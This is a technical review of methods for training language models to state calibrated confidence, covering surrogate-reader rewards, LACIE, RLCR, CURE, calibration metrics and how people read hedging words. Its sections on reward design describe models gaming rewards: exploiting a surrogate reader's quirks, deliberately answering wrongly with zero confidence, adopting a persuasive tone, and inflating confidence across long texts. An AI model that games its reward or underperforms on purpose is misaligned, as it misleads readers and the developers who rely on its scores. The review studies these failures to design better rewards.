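The surrogate was trained on the SFT model's paragraphs, and reinforcement learning moves the model's writing away from those. The model may start to use wording that the surrogate interprets differently from other readers. For example, if an unusual phrase led the surrogate to predict 95% and people to predict 70%, the model would learn to use it wherever a prediction of 95% earned the highest reward. The reward would keep rising while human readers became underconfident.

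Band and colleagues guarded against this partly with the drift penalty, which keeps the text similar to the text the surrogate was trained on. They also took the five versions of the model with the highest surrogate reward, had Claude read new paragraphs from each, and kept the version with the lowest ECE. Claude was also the reader in the final test, so gains that depended on the surrogate's quirks would mostly have disappeared there.

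Claude's mistakes are harder to detect, because Claude produced the surrogate's training data, chose the final version and judged the result. A phrase that Claude and the surrogate both misunderstand would pass every automated check. Only tests with human readers can rule this out, and the calibration of human readers' forecasts also improved.

The reward can also fail when the reader already knows the answer. If the forecaster recognises *Treasure Island* as the right answer from the question alone, the reward no longer depends on how well the paragraph hedges. The instruction to ignore background knowledge is meant to prevent this, but according to the next experiment, language models don't follow it reliably.

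### A listener who accepts or rejects

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models against a simpler reader, a listener that only accepts or rejects an answer. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Another copy of Mistral 7B played the listener and gave each answer a probability of acceptance. It was hard to keep the listener's own knowledge out of its judgments, especially since the listener and speaker were the same model, so the researchers removed the answer itself from the text. The listener then had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. Removing the answer wouldn't work for Band and colleagues' reader, which has to forecast the answer.

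An answer counted as accepted if its probability was above 0.66, the median. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then ranked the possible results:

1. A correct answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that the listener rejects
2. A correct answer that the listener rejects
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepts

From this ranking they built about 14,000 pairs of answers to the same question and trained the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The ranking places a false acceptance below a false rejection. An acceptance probability of 0.67 counts the same as one of 0.99, so the ranking is not a proper scoring rule. The training therefore rewards only putting answers on the right side of one threshold, not finer distinctions.

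Across three base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, LACIE raised the simulated listener's AUROC by an average of 20.7 percentage points and lowered its ECE by 7.8 points. Training on correctness without a listener also raised AUROC, but LACIE's models had a 13.3-point higher AUROC on average. LACIE's models also refused more questions, although no training example contained a refusal. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 25%.

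Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed answers from Mistral to five online workers, as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. They left out cases where a worker already knew the answer, and these judgements remained:

| | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Correct answer, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 10 | 24 |

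The workers rejected 10 of the model's 42 wrong answers (24%) before it was trained and 24 of 41 (59%) afterwards. They accepted almost as many correct answers as before. The result is encouraging evidence that training against a program can help people, but the test is small, and refusals may explain much of the gain. If the model also refused a quarter of these questions, about 20 of its 78 responses contained no answer for the workers to accept.

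A listener that accepts or rejects answers also rewards persuasion. Mistral learned to add details and an authoritative tone when it was right. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that people may find such a model annoying to work with.

### Rewarding the stated number directly

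Most of the newer work leaves out the reader. The model states a number after its answer, and a formula compares the number with the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With v = 1 for a right answer, v = 0 for a wrong one and p for the stated confidence,

reward = v − (p − v)²

This reward, like Wu and colleagues', is correctness minus the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model gives p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The expected reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence accurately.

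Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty in writing and then gives a number. The table compares it with the untrained model and with a model trained on correctness alone:

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets |
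|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the stated confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, though accuracy is one point lower. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE of 0.21 is still large, but the AUROC is as good as on HotpotQA. The model's confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on unfamiliar questions, even though its overall level is off. By contrast, CalibSFT, the supervised training on mathematics, lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks but made AUROC worse.

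Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. When Damani and colleagues had the correctness-only model write the same analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they left the analysis out of the RLCR model's responses, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

RLCR rewards each answer without comparing it to other possible answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions. A reader who asked twice could be told that two incompatible answers were both likely. Decision-based reinforcement learning directly discourages this within a paragraph through the penalty on the sum.

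*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR formula written out. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. A model that is right equally often and always states 35.8% confidence would score 0.230, so the trained model's stated confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones.

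They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning reached an uncertain point. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%, so the marker, like LACIE's listener, depends on a single threshold. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain comes from formatting, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

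### When a wrong answer pays

A model can game a reward based on its stated confidence, regardless of how anyone reads the text. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier score alone, it gets the best possible score, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success loses 0.24 on average.

Adding a reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough. The table gives the expected reward for a model that states its true chance of being right:

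| True chance | − Brier | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

"Correctness − Brier" is the only column in which a higher chance of being correct always earns a higher reward. If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score instead, a model should give up on every question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With the log score, that threshold is about 65%.

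*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition under which a calibration reward never favors less accurate answers. Let a right answer with confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one g(c). If the pair is proper, an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of success at the rate f(c) − g(c). This difference is smallest near c = 0, so the reward is safe if a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition because both answers earn 0 at c = 0. Doubling its Brier penalty violates the condition, since the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0.

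They then trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random, and measured accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| − Brier, or log score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

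With twice the Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. Some responses were only "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

An unsafe reward doesn't always do this much damage. The same two mixed rewards lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on the unmodified HotpotQA, but reduced it to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A developer who tests an unsafe reward on only one dataset could therefore easily miss the damage. Safe rewards don't guarantee accuracy either. On the easier of those mathematics problems, a model trained with one safe reward, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, scored 33%, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone.

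Safe rewards all have the same ideal solution, but some penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues also found that models trained on those rewards generally ended up less overconfident. A developer can therefore choose the direction of the remaining error, for example towards caution in a medical product.

Decision-based reinforcement learning, the method of Band and colleagues, uses the log score but avoids the problem because it scores the probability that the reader assigns to the true answer. RLCR and similar methods score the model's confidence that its own answer is right, and a model can make its correctness easy to predict by answering badly. With decision-based learning, a paragraph that offers only a wrong answer with 0% confidence leaves the true answer with the minimum probability of 0.0001, which gives the worst possible log score. The same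 term rewards both accuracy and calibration, so they don't have to be weighted against each other.

### Several claims in one text

For longer texts, *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to attach a confidence score to each statement. It reports that this method gives better calibration than earlier ones, takes less compute to run, and produces gains that transfer to other datasets and to short answers.

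Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, split an answer into separate claims, each with its own confidence. They argue against using a joint reward such as RLCR's for long texts. Two responses to the same request usually contain different claims, so the difference in their rewards reflects the claims far more than the confidence. As the model's claims improve, the easiest way for it to increase its reward is to state high confidence everywhere. Damani and colleagues did not have this problem with short answers, so it seems to come from having many claims.

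CURE therefore trains calibration and factual accuracy separately. First, a larger model corrects the confidence numbers in a response without changing its claims, and CURE trains the smaller model to prefer the corrected version. CURE then gives each true claim 0.4 points and each false one −0.6. It applies this reward only to the words of the claims, so the reward doesn't directly train the confidence numbers.

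On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual requests, AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original model to 0.667, and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189. The Brier score on biographies was 0.268, which is also worse than the 0.225 of a model that assigned 65.9% confidence to every claim. CURE makes models more accurate, but the evidence that it makes their confidence more useful is mixed.

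CURE's scoring also discourages the doctor from mentioning less likely conditions. A claim with probability p earns p − 0.6 points on average, so it is worth including only if p is above 0.6. At inference, a threshold removes more of the uncertain claims. CURE would therefore leave out "Condition B is also possible, at about 30%", whereas the log score of a reader's forecast rewards such sentences.

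*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the clinical note. Its model writes the findings for a chest X-ray and then a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is a log score whose target is the report's quality, a number between 0 and 1 that another language model assigns by comparing the report with a radiologist's. Used alone, this reward would encourage the model to write bad reports and give them a confidence of 0. The researchers prevent this by training only the confidence numbers.

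Training with the log score gave an expected calibration error of 0.106 for whole reports, compared with 0.206 for supervised training on the same quality scores and 0.642 for prompting alone. The correlation between confidence and quality was 0.43, compared with 0.16 for supervised training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues attribute the advantage to the log score treating 7 as close to 8, whereas supervised training treats the numbers as unrelated labels.

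With a separate confidence for each sentence, ECE was 0.239. Only 53 of more than 6,000 sentences had a confidence of 10 out of 10, and just 64% of those were right. Three clinical raters also scored 50 reports, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.27 with report-level confidence, better than the 0.07 from prompting. That is still too weak to let a radiologist skip the reports with high confidence.

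### From numbers to words

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing what is true. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly rewards the faithfulness of the confidence numbers that a model states after each sentence. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness and calibration to the truth.

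Their new element is to have the model predict how faithful its own numbers are. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Responses with above-average faithfulness get an extra weight of

1 + [1 − (predicted share of faithful numbers − actual share)²]

If half of the numbers are faithful, the weight is 1.99 when the model predicted 60% and 1.84 when it predicted 90%. Even a serious misjudgement therefore changes the weight by less than 10%. The weight is always at least 1, so it also gives faithfulness more influence overall, which may explain some of the benefit. The paper reports results up to 63% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and gains on ten tasks after training on one dataset.

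Another language model then rewrites the response, replacing each number with a suitable hedge. A developer can change the style or audience without retraining, and human judges preferred the rewritten responses to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But the reward doesn't depend on how readers interpret the hedges, so if people take "probably" to mean 60% and the rewriter uses it for 80%, training won't correct the mismatch. If the reward depended on a reader's forecasts, the mismatch would make those forecasts worse, and the model would learn to choose another word.

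Methods that leave out the reader can check every claim in a long text and give feedback on all of them. Band and colleagues test each paragraph with a single question, so the reward for the paragraph about the apple barrel depends on the book's title and is unaffected by whether the boy overhears a plot. But checking every claim requires a program that can judge each one, and a model can exploit that program too. Liu and Wang had to add a check for relevance because a model could otherwise collect points for true statements that don't answer the request. Such statements earn nothing under decision-based reinforcement learning, because they don't help a reader who asks a question about the topic. Asking several questions about each paragraph would extend its reward to more of the claims, but would require more forecasts per paragraph.

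## Tests with simulated and instructed readers

Band and colleagues test hedged paragraphs much as they train on them. They compare a reader's forecast with the known answer to a question, this time using questions the model has not seen. Nobody has to grade the text itself, but every result depends on the reader and the reader's instructions.

### The simulated reader

The simulated reader is Claude 2, prompted separately for each of the surrogate reader's two steps. Another prompt is used to check the top answer against the correct one, so that "HER2-negative" and "human epidermal growth factor receptor 2-negative" count as the same. Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, does this check for the science and biomedical questions.

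A program can read many paragraphs, so the test sets could be large, with 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, 10,638 from Jeopardy, 13,679 from SciQ and 1,515 from BioASQ. On TriviaQA, the 95% confidence interval for an ECE extends only about 0.01 on either side, so the improvement from 0.166 to 0.108 with reinforcement learning is not due to chance.

As in training, the prompts tell Claude to ignore what it already knows, so the results apply to a reader who relies entirely on the text, whereas a doctor reading a clinical note also has her own knowledge. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a method for evaluating science news, measures background knowledge instead of forbidding its use. Readers answer questions before and after reading an article, and the score is the gain in accuracy. Its simulated readers write a short note of what they remember and answer the second time from the note alone. The researchers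 tuned the simulation to match how human participants answered, including how often they said "I don't know". The same design could measure how much a hedged paragraph improves a reader's forecast.

### The human study

Band and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with paid online workers. They sent one question with three paragraphs to 117 people, and 32 gave the expected responses. These 32 took a test of about an hour, and the best 15 went on to the main study. Both screening rounds used only examples with an unambiguous reading. The main study covered 1,008 randomly chosen questions, including ambiguous ones, with a paragraph from each of three models. The researchers told workers to read the paragraphs literally and ignore anything they already knew about the answer, and gave them worked examples that expressed confidence in numbers.

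| Model | Accuracy, Claude | Accuracy, people | ECE, Claude | ECE, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged text, rewarded for correctness | 63.3% | 59.6% | 0.367 | 0.404 |
| SFT on summaries | 61.0% | 57.4% | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| Decision-based reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 60.1% | 0.108 | 0.116 |

People's forecasts were about as well calibrated as Claude's. The confidence intervals for the two hedging models overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145), but the difference is more than twice its standard error, assuming the two sets of forecasts are independent. For all three models, accuracy was about four points lower with people. The workers may have judged answers more strictly, or the sample of questions may have been harder than average.

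On individual paragraphs, people and Claude agreed much less. For the final model, the correlation between their confidence levels was 0.626, so Claude's confidence accounts for only about 39% of the variation in people's. Vague text doesn't fully explain this, because workers who read the same paragraphs had a correlation of 0.886 with each other, though this is based on only about 50 questions. Two readers can have the same ECE and still disagree about many paragraphs, because ECE compares each reader only with the truth. Claude is therefore a reasonable substitute for people when ranking these three models, but less reliable for predicting what a person would conclude from a particular paragraph. The surrogate reader that supplied the training reward was trained on Claude's forecasts for individual paragraphs.

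The screening probably makes even 0.626 a little too high. Five of the fifteen workers got perfect scores on the hour-long test, but in the main study their agreement with Claude fell below 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Band and colleagues removed these workers' labels. Elsewhere they use kappa for judgments of whether an answer is right, which is mostly a matter of fact, so these workers had probably stopped paying attention. But removing the people who disagree most with Claude raises the reported agreement. A few planted questions with obvious answers would have caught careless workers without using Claude as the standard.

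A second weakness is that the workers saw the correct answer while reporting their confidence. Knowing that the book is *Treasure Island* may lead someone to read "most likely *Treasure Island*" as more confident than they otherwise would. This matters less for numerical hedges such as "a 75% chance", which made up most of the hedges on the main answer.

The study supports only the conclusion that ten attentive people told to take "75%" to mean 75% can make reasonably calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs. It doesn't show what people do without such instructions. The workers also reported only their top probability, so we don't know whether human readers' probabilities for the less likely answers were calibrated. All the results on Jeopardy, science and biomedical questions rely on Claude alone as the simulated reader.

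A program can also simulate a less disciplined reader. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) tested simulated decision-makers on 60 clinical problems based on US medical licensing questions, each with one neutral and six slanted wordings. Those prompted to act like humans were generally more biased than those prompted to act rationally, and slightly more confident, but neither type fully behaved as theory predicts. A simulated reader of this kind would need its own comparison with people before anyone relied on it.

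### Five hundred biographies

A test that asks one question per paragraph leaves most claims unchecked. The test on 500 biographies instead scores every factual claim. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, removed the subjective ones, and checked the rest against passages from Wikipedia. It also assigned each claim a confidence level, copying the number if the text gave one and otherwise using a fixed table of phrases and their probabilities as a guide.

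| Model | True claims | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unhedged, rewarded for correctness | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT on summaries | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Llama 2 7B, decision-based reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4, ordinary request | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, with an instruction to give probabilities | 76.0% | 0.210 |

Training on one question per paragraph evidently improved the hedges on other claims too, though an ECE of 0.266 is still large. Band and colleagues credit the higher accuracy to vaguer claims, which can raise accuracy without telling the reader more. For example, the unhedged biography of Rory Byrne gives his birth year as 1949. He was born in 1944, so the claim counts as false, but "born in the 1940s" would count as true. In a biography with ten claims, four of them true, this change would raise accuracy from 40% to 50%, although the reader would learn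 only the decade of his birth.

*LoGU* (2024), another method for long text, also reports the number of false claims. This count would reveal when a model has improved its percentage only by adding safe statements, because the number of errors would stay the same. It wouldn't reveal the loss of detail when 1949 is changed to the 1940s, because that change does remove an error.

### How the scoring conventions affect the results

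Band and colleagues give every unhedged answer a confidence of 1, so an unhedged model's ECE equals 1 minus its accuracy. In the human study, the unhedged model had an accuracy of 59.6% and an ECE of 0.404, as one would expect if the workers put 100% on practically every answer. This supports the assumption for readers who take answers literally.

Readers who have learned to discount such a model, and put 60% on everything it says, would have an ECE of 0.004. The drop from 0.404 to 0.116 is therefore a gain for readers who believe whatever they read. Hedges can help readers who already discount flat claims by showing which answers deserve more or less than 60%, but ECE doesn't measure that.

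The convention also lets accuracy affect comparisons of calibration between models. In the biography table, the final Llama model has a slightly lower ECE than GPT-4 given an ordinary request, but more than half of the Llama model's claims are false, compared with 28% of GPT-4's. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities lowered its ECE by 0.072, but it also raised its accuracy, which alone would have lowered ECE by 0.041 if GPT-4 had kept stating every claim flatly.

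When a paragraph doesn't answer the reader's question, Band and colleagues count it as a wrong answer with a confidence of 1, the harshest possible treatment. A model that learns to stay on topic can therefore lower its ECE without hedging any better. They say such cases are rare, and the unhedged model was also trained with a reward for answering correctly, so this is unlikely to explain the main result. Reporting missing answers separately would show how much this effect contributes to the smaller difference between SFT and reinforcement learning.

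The choice of the final model may also have introduced bias, because Band and colleagues picked the version with the lowest ECE on 1,000 validation questions with Claude as the reader. They chose the unhedged model in the same way, although for that model the lowest ECE just means the highest accuracy. The test questions were separate, so a version that did well in validation by luck would have lost its advantage, but one that suited Claude's way of reading would have kept it. The ECE was 0.116 with human readers and 0.108 with Claude, which suggests that this effect was small on trivia.

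The more basic problem is the constant forecaster, whom ECE can't expose. The reliability diagrams for the hedging models cover a wide range of confidence levels and stay close to the diagonal on TriviaQA, so these models don't put the same number on everything. But a diagram is hard to compare across many models, and the Brier score can supply the missing number. If all forecasts in a bin are equal and a is the overall accuracy, then

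Brier = Σ share × (confidence − accuracy in the bin)² + a(1 − a) − Σ share × (accuracy in the bin − a)²

The first term measures miscalibration. The second depends only on how often the model is right. The third, which is subtracted, measures how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero for a forecaster who always gives the same number. For the twenty invented predictions in the first section, the Brier score is 0.030 + 0.240 − 0.015 = 0.255.

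Calibrated but uninformative confidence also occurs in practice. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B. The one with the lowest ECE, 0.013, had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. Another had the best AUROC, 0.638, but an ECE of 0.242. A developer who looked only at ECE would pick the first method and learn nothing from it beyond the model's average accuracy. This is why *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) likewise evaluates 24 methods on both calibration and how well they rank answers.

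### When an answer is partly right

Trivia questions have short answers that are either right or wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that long answers are often partly right, which makes "70% confident" ambiguous. It could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that 70% of it is correct.

They represent both an answer's correctness and the model's confidence as distributions instead of single numbers. On three of their four datasets, GPT-4 grades an answer on a scale such as 0 to 5, and the possible grades form a distribution because graders can disagree. The model's confidence is a distribution over the same grades. One way to get it is to have the model grade its own answer repeatedly, and another is to measure how similar the answer is to other samples. A full statement of confidence then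 has the form "I am 60% confident that this answer is 80% correct".

Huang and colleagues use three measures:

- ECE-M takes each grade in turn, computes the ECE of the probability that the model gave to it, and averages the results, weighted by how often each grade occurs.
- Correlation compares the expected grade according to the model with the expected grade according to the grader.
- Selective F1 measures how well the confidence picks out answers above a chosen standard.

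ECE-M on its own can be badly misleading. Suppose answers are spread evenly over grades 1 to 5, and a model always predicts grade 0 with certainty. For each grade that occurs, the model's probability is 0 and the true frequency is 0.2, so the gap is 0.2. The gap for grade 0 is 1, but it has no weight because no answer gets that grade. So a forecast that is always wrong has an ECE-M of only 0.2.

One baseline in the experiments did something like this. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, it put nearly all of its confidence on grade 0. Its ECE-M was 28.2%, slightly better than the 29.0% for repeated self-grading, but the baseline's correlation with the actual grades was only 0.7% and its selective F1 was 0. The best method, comparing samples, had an ECE-M of 18.3% and a correlation of 46.8%. Huang and colleagues cite the grade-0 baseline as a reason to report all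 three measures.

Graded correctness suits summaries and explanations, which can't be reduced to a short answer to one question. It depends more on the grader, though, and Huang and colleagues expect both GPT-4 and people to struggle with grading as tasks become more subjective. A more important limitation for linguistic calibration is that the confidence comes from a separate procedure and never appears in the text. A program can use it to pass difficult requests to a stronger model, which worked in their tests. But a doctor who learns that a note is probably 80% correct still doesn't know whether the doubtful part is the diagnosis or the date of admission.

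### Newer protocols for long text

Open-ended requests let each model choose what to write about. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UNCLE* that this makes earlier comparisons unfair, including those of Band and colleagues, because one model may hedge about a film's plot and another about its awards. The criticism applies to the biographies, but much less to the trivia test, where every model is tested on the same hidden question.

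UNCLE instead lists the facts that an answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time, so a model can't improve its score by leaving out a fact such as a birth date. Its roughly 4,000 requests are about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and every fact has a known answer. Yang and colleagues first ask the model about each fact five times, and call the fact unknown to the model if all five answers are wrong. When instructed to express uncertainty, ten models from 2023 and 2024 did so for only 0.8% to 6.0% of the unknown facts in their long answers.

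However, UNCLE treats hedging as binary. It counts both "a 90% chance" and "a 10% chance" as uncertain, so the results don't measure calibration. It also counts a fact as known if the model gets it right once in five attempts, and deducts points if the model hedges, even though a calibrated model should express serious doubt.

Calibration error also depends on the size of the unit scored. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) scored stated confidence on biographies by claim and by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ECE was 0.23 by claim and 0.48 by sentence, and for GPT-4o it was 0.09 and 0.28. One likely reason is that a sentence with several claims is right only if all of them are. An ECE for long text is therefore hard to interpret unless the unit is stated.

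Most of these tests rely on a language model to split and check the text. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid this by using tasks whose long answers a program can compute in advance, such as multiplying matrices or converting a strand of DNA into its complement. They could therefore mark every number or letter as right or wrong. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

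They compute AUROC in two ways. The first pools units from all answers, so a model can score well by being confident on easy tasks and doubtful on hard ones. The second compares only units within the same answer, and many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 on it, often little better than chance. Band and colleagues pool claims across biographies, so their ECE could also look good if a model were merely more confident about famous people, which wouldn't help the reader of a single biography know which of its claims to doubt.

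Amit and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering improved accuracy and ECE but lowered AUROC by 23% on average. In their statistical analysis, the higher accuracy accounted for all of the improvement in ECE. ECE can therefore improve while a model gets worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors. These results concern confidence computed mainly from the probabilities of the model's words, on tasks very different from ordinary prose, so they don't show that hedges would behave the same way.

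### What a sound evaluation would report

Evaluators of hedged text should first report who the readers were and what instructions they had. At least one reader should have had no part in training the model or choosing the final version. Before seeing the correct answer, human readers should give a probability for every answer they consider. Evaluators can then judge a simulated reader's agreement with people against how well people agree with each other.

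Evaluations should report a reliability diagram, a Brier score and an AUROC alongside accuracy and ECE. They should also include a comparison with a reader who uses the model's average accuracy as their confidence in every answer. In the human study, such a reader of the final model's paragraphs would have had an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.240, so hedges are useful only if they bring readers' Brier score below 0.240. Evaluations should also score the probabilities of less likely answers, since the doctor's decision about condition B depends on those probabilities. For models that list several answers, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) computes ECE for the top answer and for all answers together, then checks whether the total confidence in the list matches how often the list contains the right answer.

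For a long text, the evaluation should ask several questions about each paragraph, chosen before the model writes it and at a fixed level of detail. It should count missing answers separately and compute AUROC within each text as well as across texts. It should also repeat the test with reworded requests, because ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't measure whether a model's confidence changes with the wording, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out.

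## Studies of what hedging words mean to people and models

To score the hedges in biographies, Band and colleagues used a short table of phrases like "unlikely" from a 1990 study by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a longer table of 115 phrases from three older studies and a meta-analysis of how people read them. The two tables give different numbers for the same words:

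| Phrase | Wallsten | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5% | 8% |
| Doubtful | 10% | 25% |
| Improbable | 10% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 20% |
| Possible | 30% | 46% |
| Tossup | 50% | 50% |
| Good chance | 65% | 72% |
| Likely | 75% | 66% |
| Probable | 75% | 68% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 92% |

The two tables also rank the phrases differently. "Good chance" is weaker than "likely" in Wallsten's table and stronger in the newer one. The choice of table therefore affects a model's score. If the claims that a model calls "likely" are true 66% of the time, the model is well calibrated according to the newer table but overconfident by 9 points according to Wallsten's.

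The newer table has an inconsistency. It puts "absolutely certain" at 92%, below "certain" at 96%, probably because the two values come from different groups of people using different scales.

Averages also hide how much people differ. In one of the studies behind the newer table, about a quarter of people took "likely" to mean less than 55%, and another quarter took it to mean more than 85%. The problem is worse for "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies in which people split into two groups, one reading the word as close to 0% and the other as close to 50%.

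### Three readers of "likely"

Suppose a model writes "likely" on claims that are true 75% of the time, and three people read them:

| Reader | Takes "likely" to mean | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |
| Carla | 90% | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| Average of the three readings | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |

An evaluator who converts "likely" to the average of the three readers' interpretations will conclude that the model is perfectly calibrated, even though two of the readers are off by 15 points. An evaluator who averages the readers' errors instead will find an error of 10 points.

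Collecting forecasts from real people doesn't always reveal the problem either. Suppose the model also writes "almost certain" on claims that are true 90% of the time and "a good chance" on claims that are true 60% of the time. A cautious reader takes "almost certain" to mean 75%, and a trusting reader takes "a good chance" to mean 75%. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of these forecasts, they land in the same bin, where 75% of the claims are true. The two 15-point errors cancel out, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. To detect the errors, the evaluator has to compute ECE separately for each reader, which takes many forecasts per person.

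These errors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose Carla is the doctor, and her treatment does four times as much harm to a patient without condition A as good to a patient with it. She should treat only if the probability of A is above 80%. She takes "likely" to mean 90%, so she treats and expects an average gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per patient. The real average is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. Anna's estimate is too low. If she loses 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for saying "I don't know", she stays silent and loses 0.3, when she would have lost only 0.25 on average by answering.

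The model can't fix this by choosing a better word, because a stronger one would help Anna but make Carla even more overconfident. Training on one reader's forecasts, as in decision-based reinforcement learning, would adjust the model's wording to that reader without correcting for how others interpret it. Band and colleagues leave it to future work to tailor the interpretation of hedges to a particular population.

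### How models read hedging words

Simulated readers are useful only if they interpret hedges roughly as people do. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models 11 words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked what probability each one expresses. They asked 10 times per phrase and compared the answers with averages from the 20 human studies.

The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and matched them almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, the models gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Since people split into two groups on this word, the models' 51% may be closer to many people's reading of it than the human average is.

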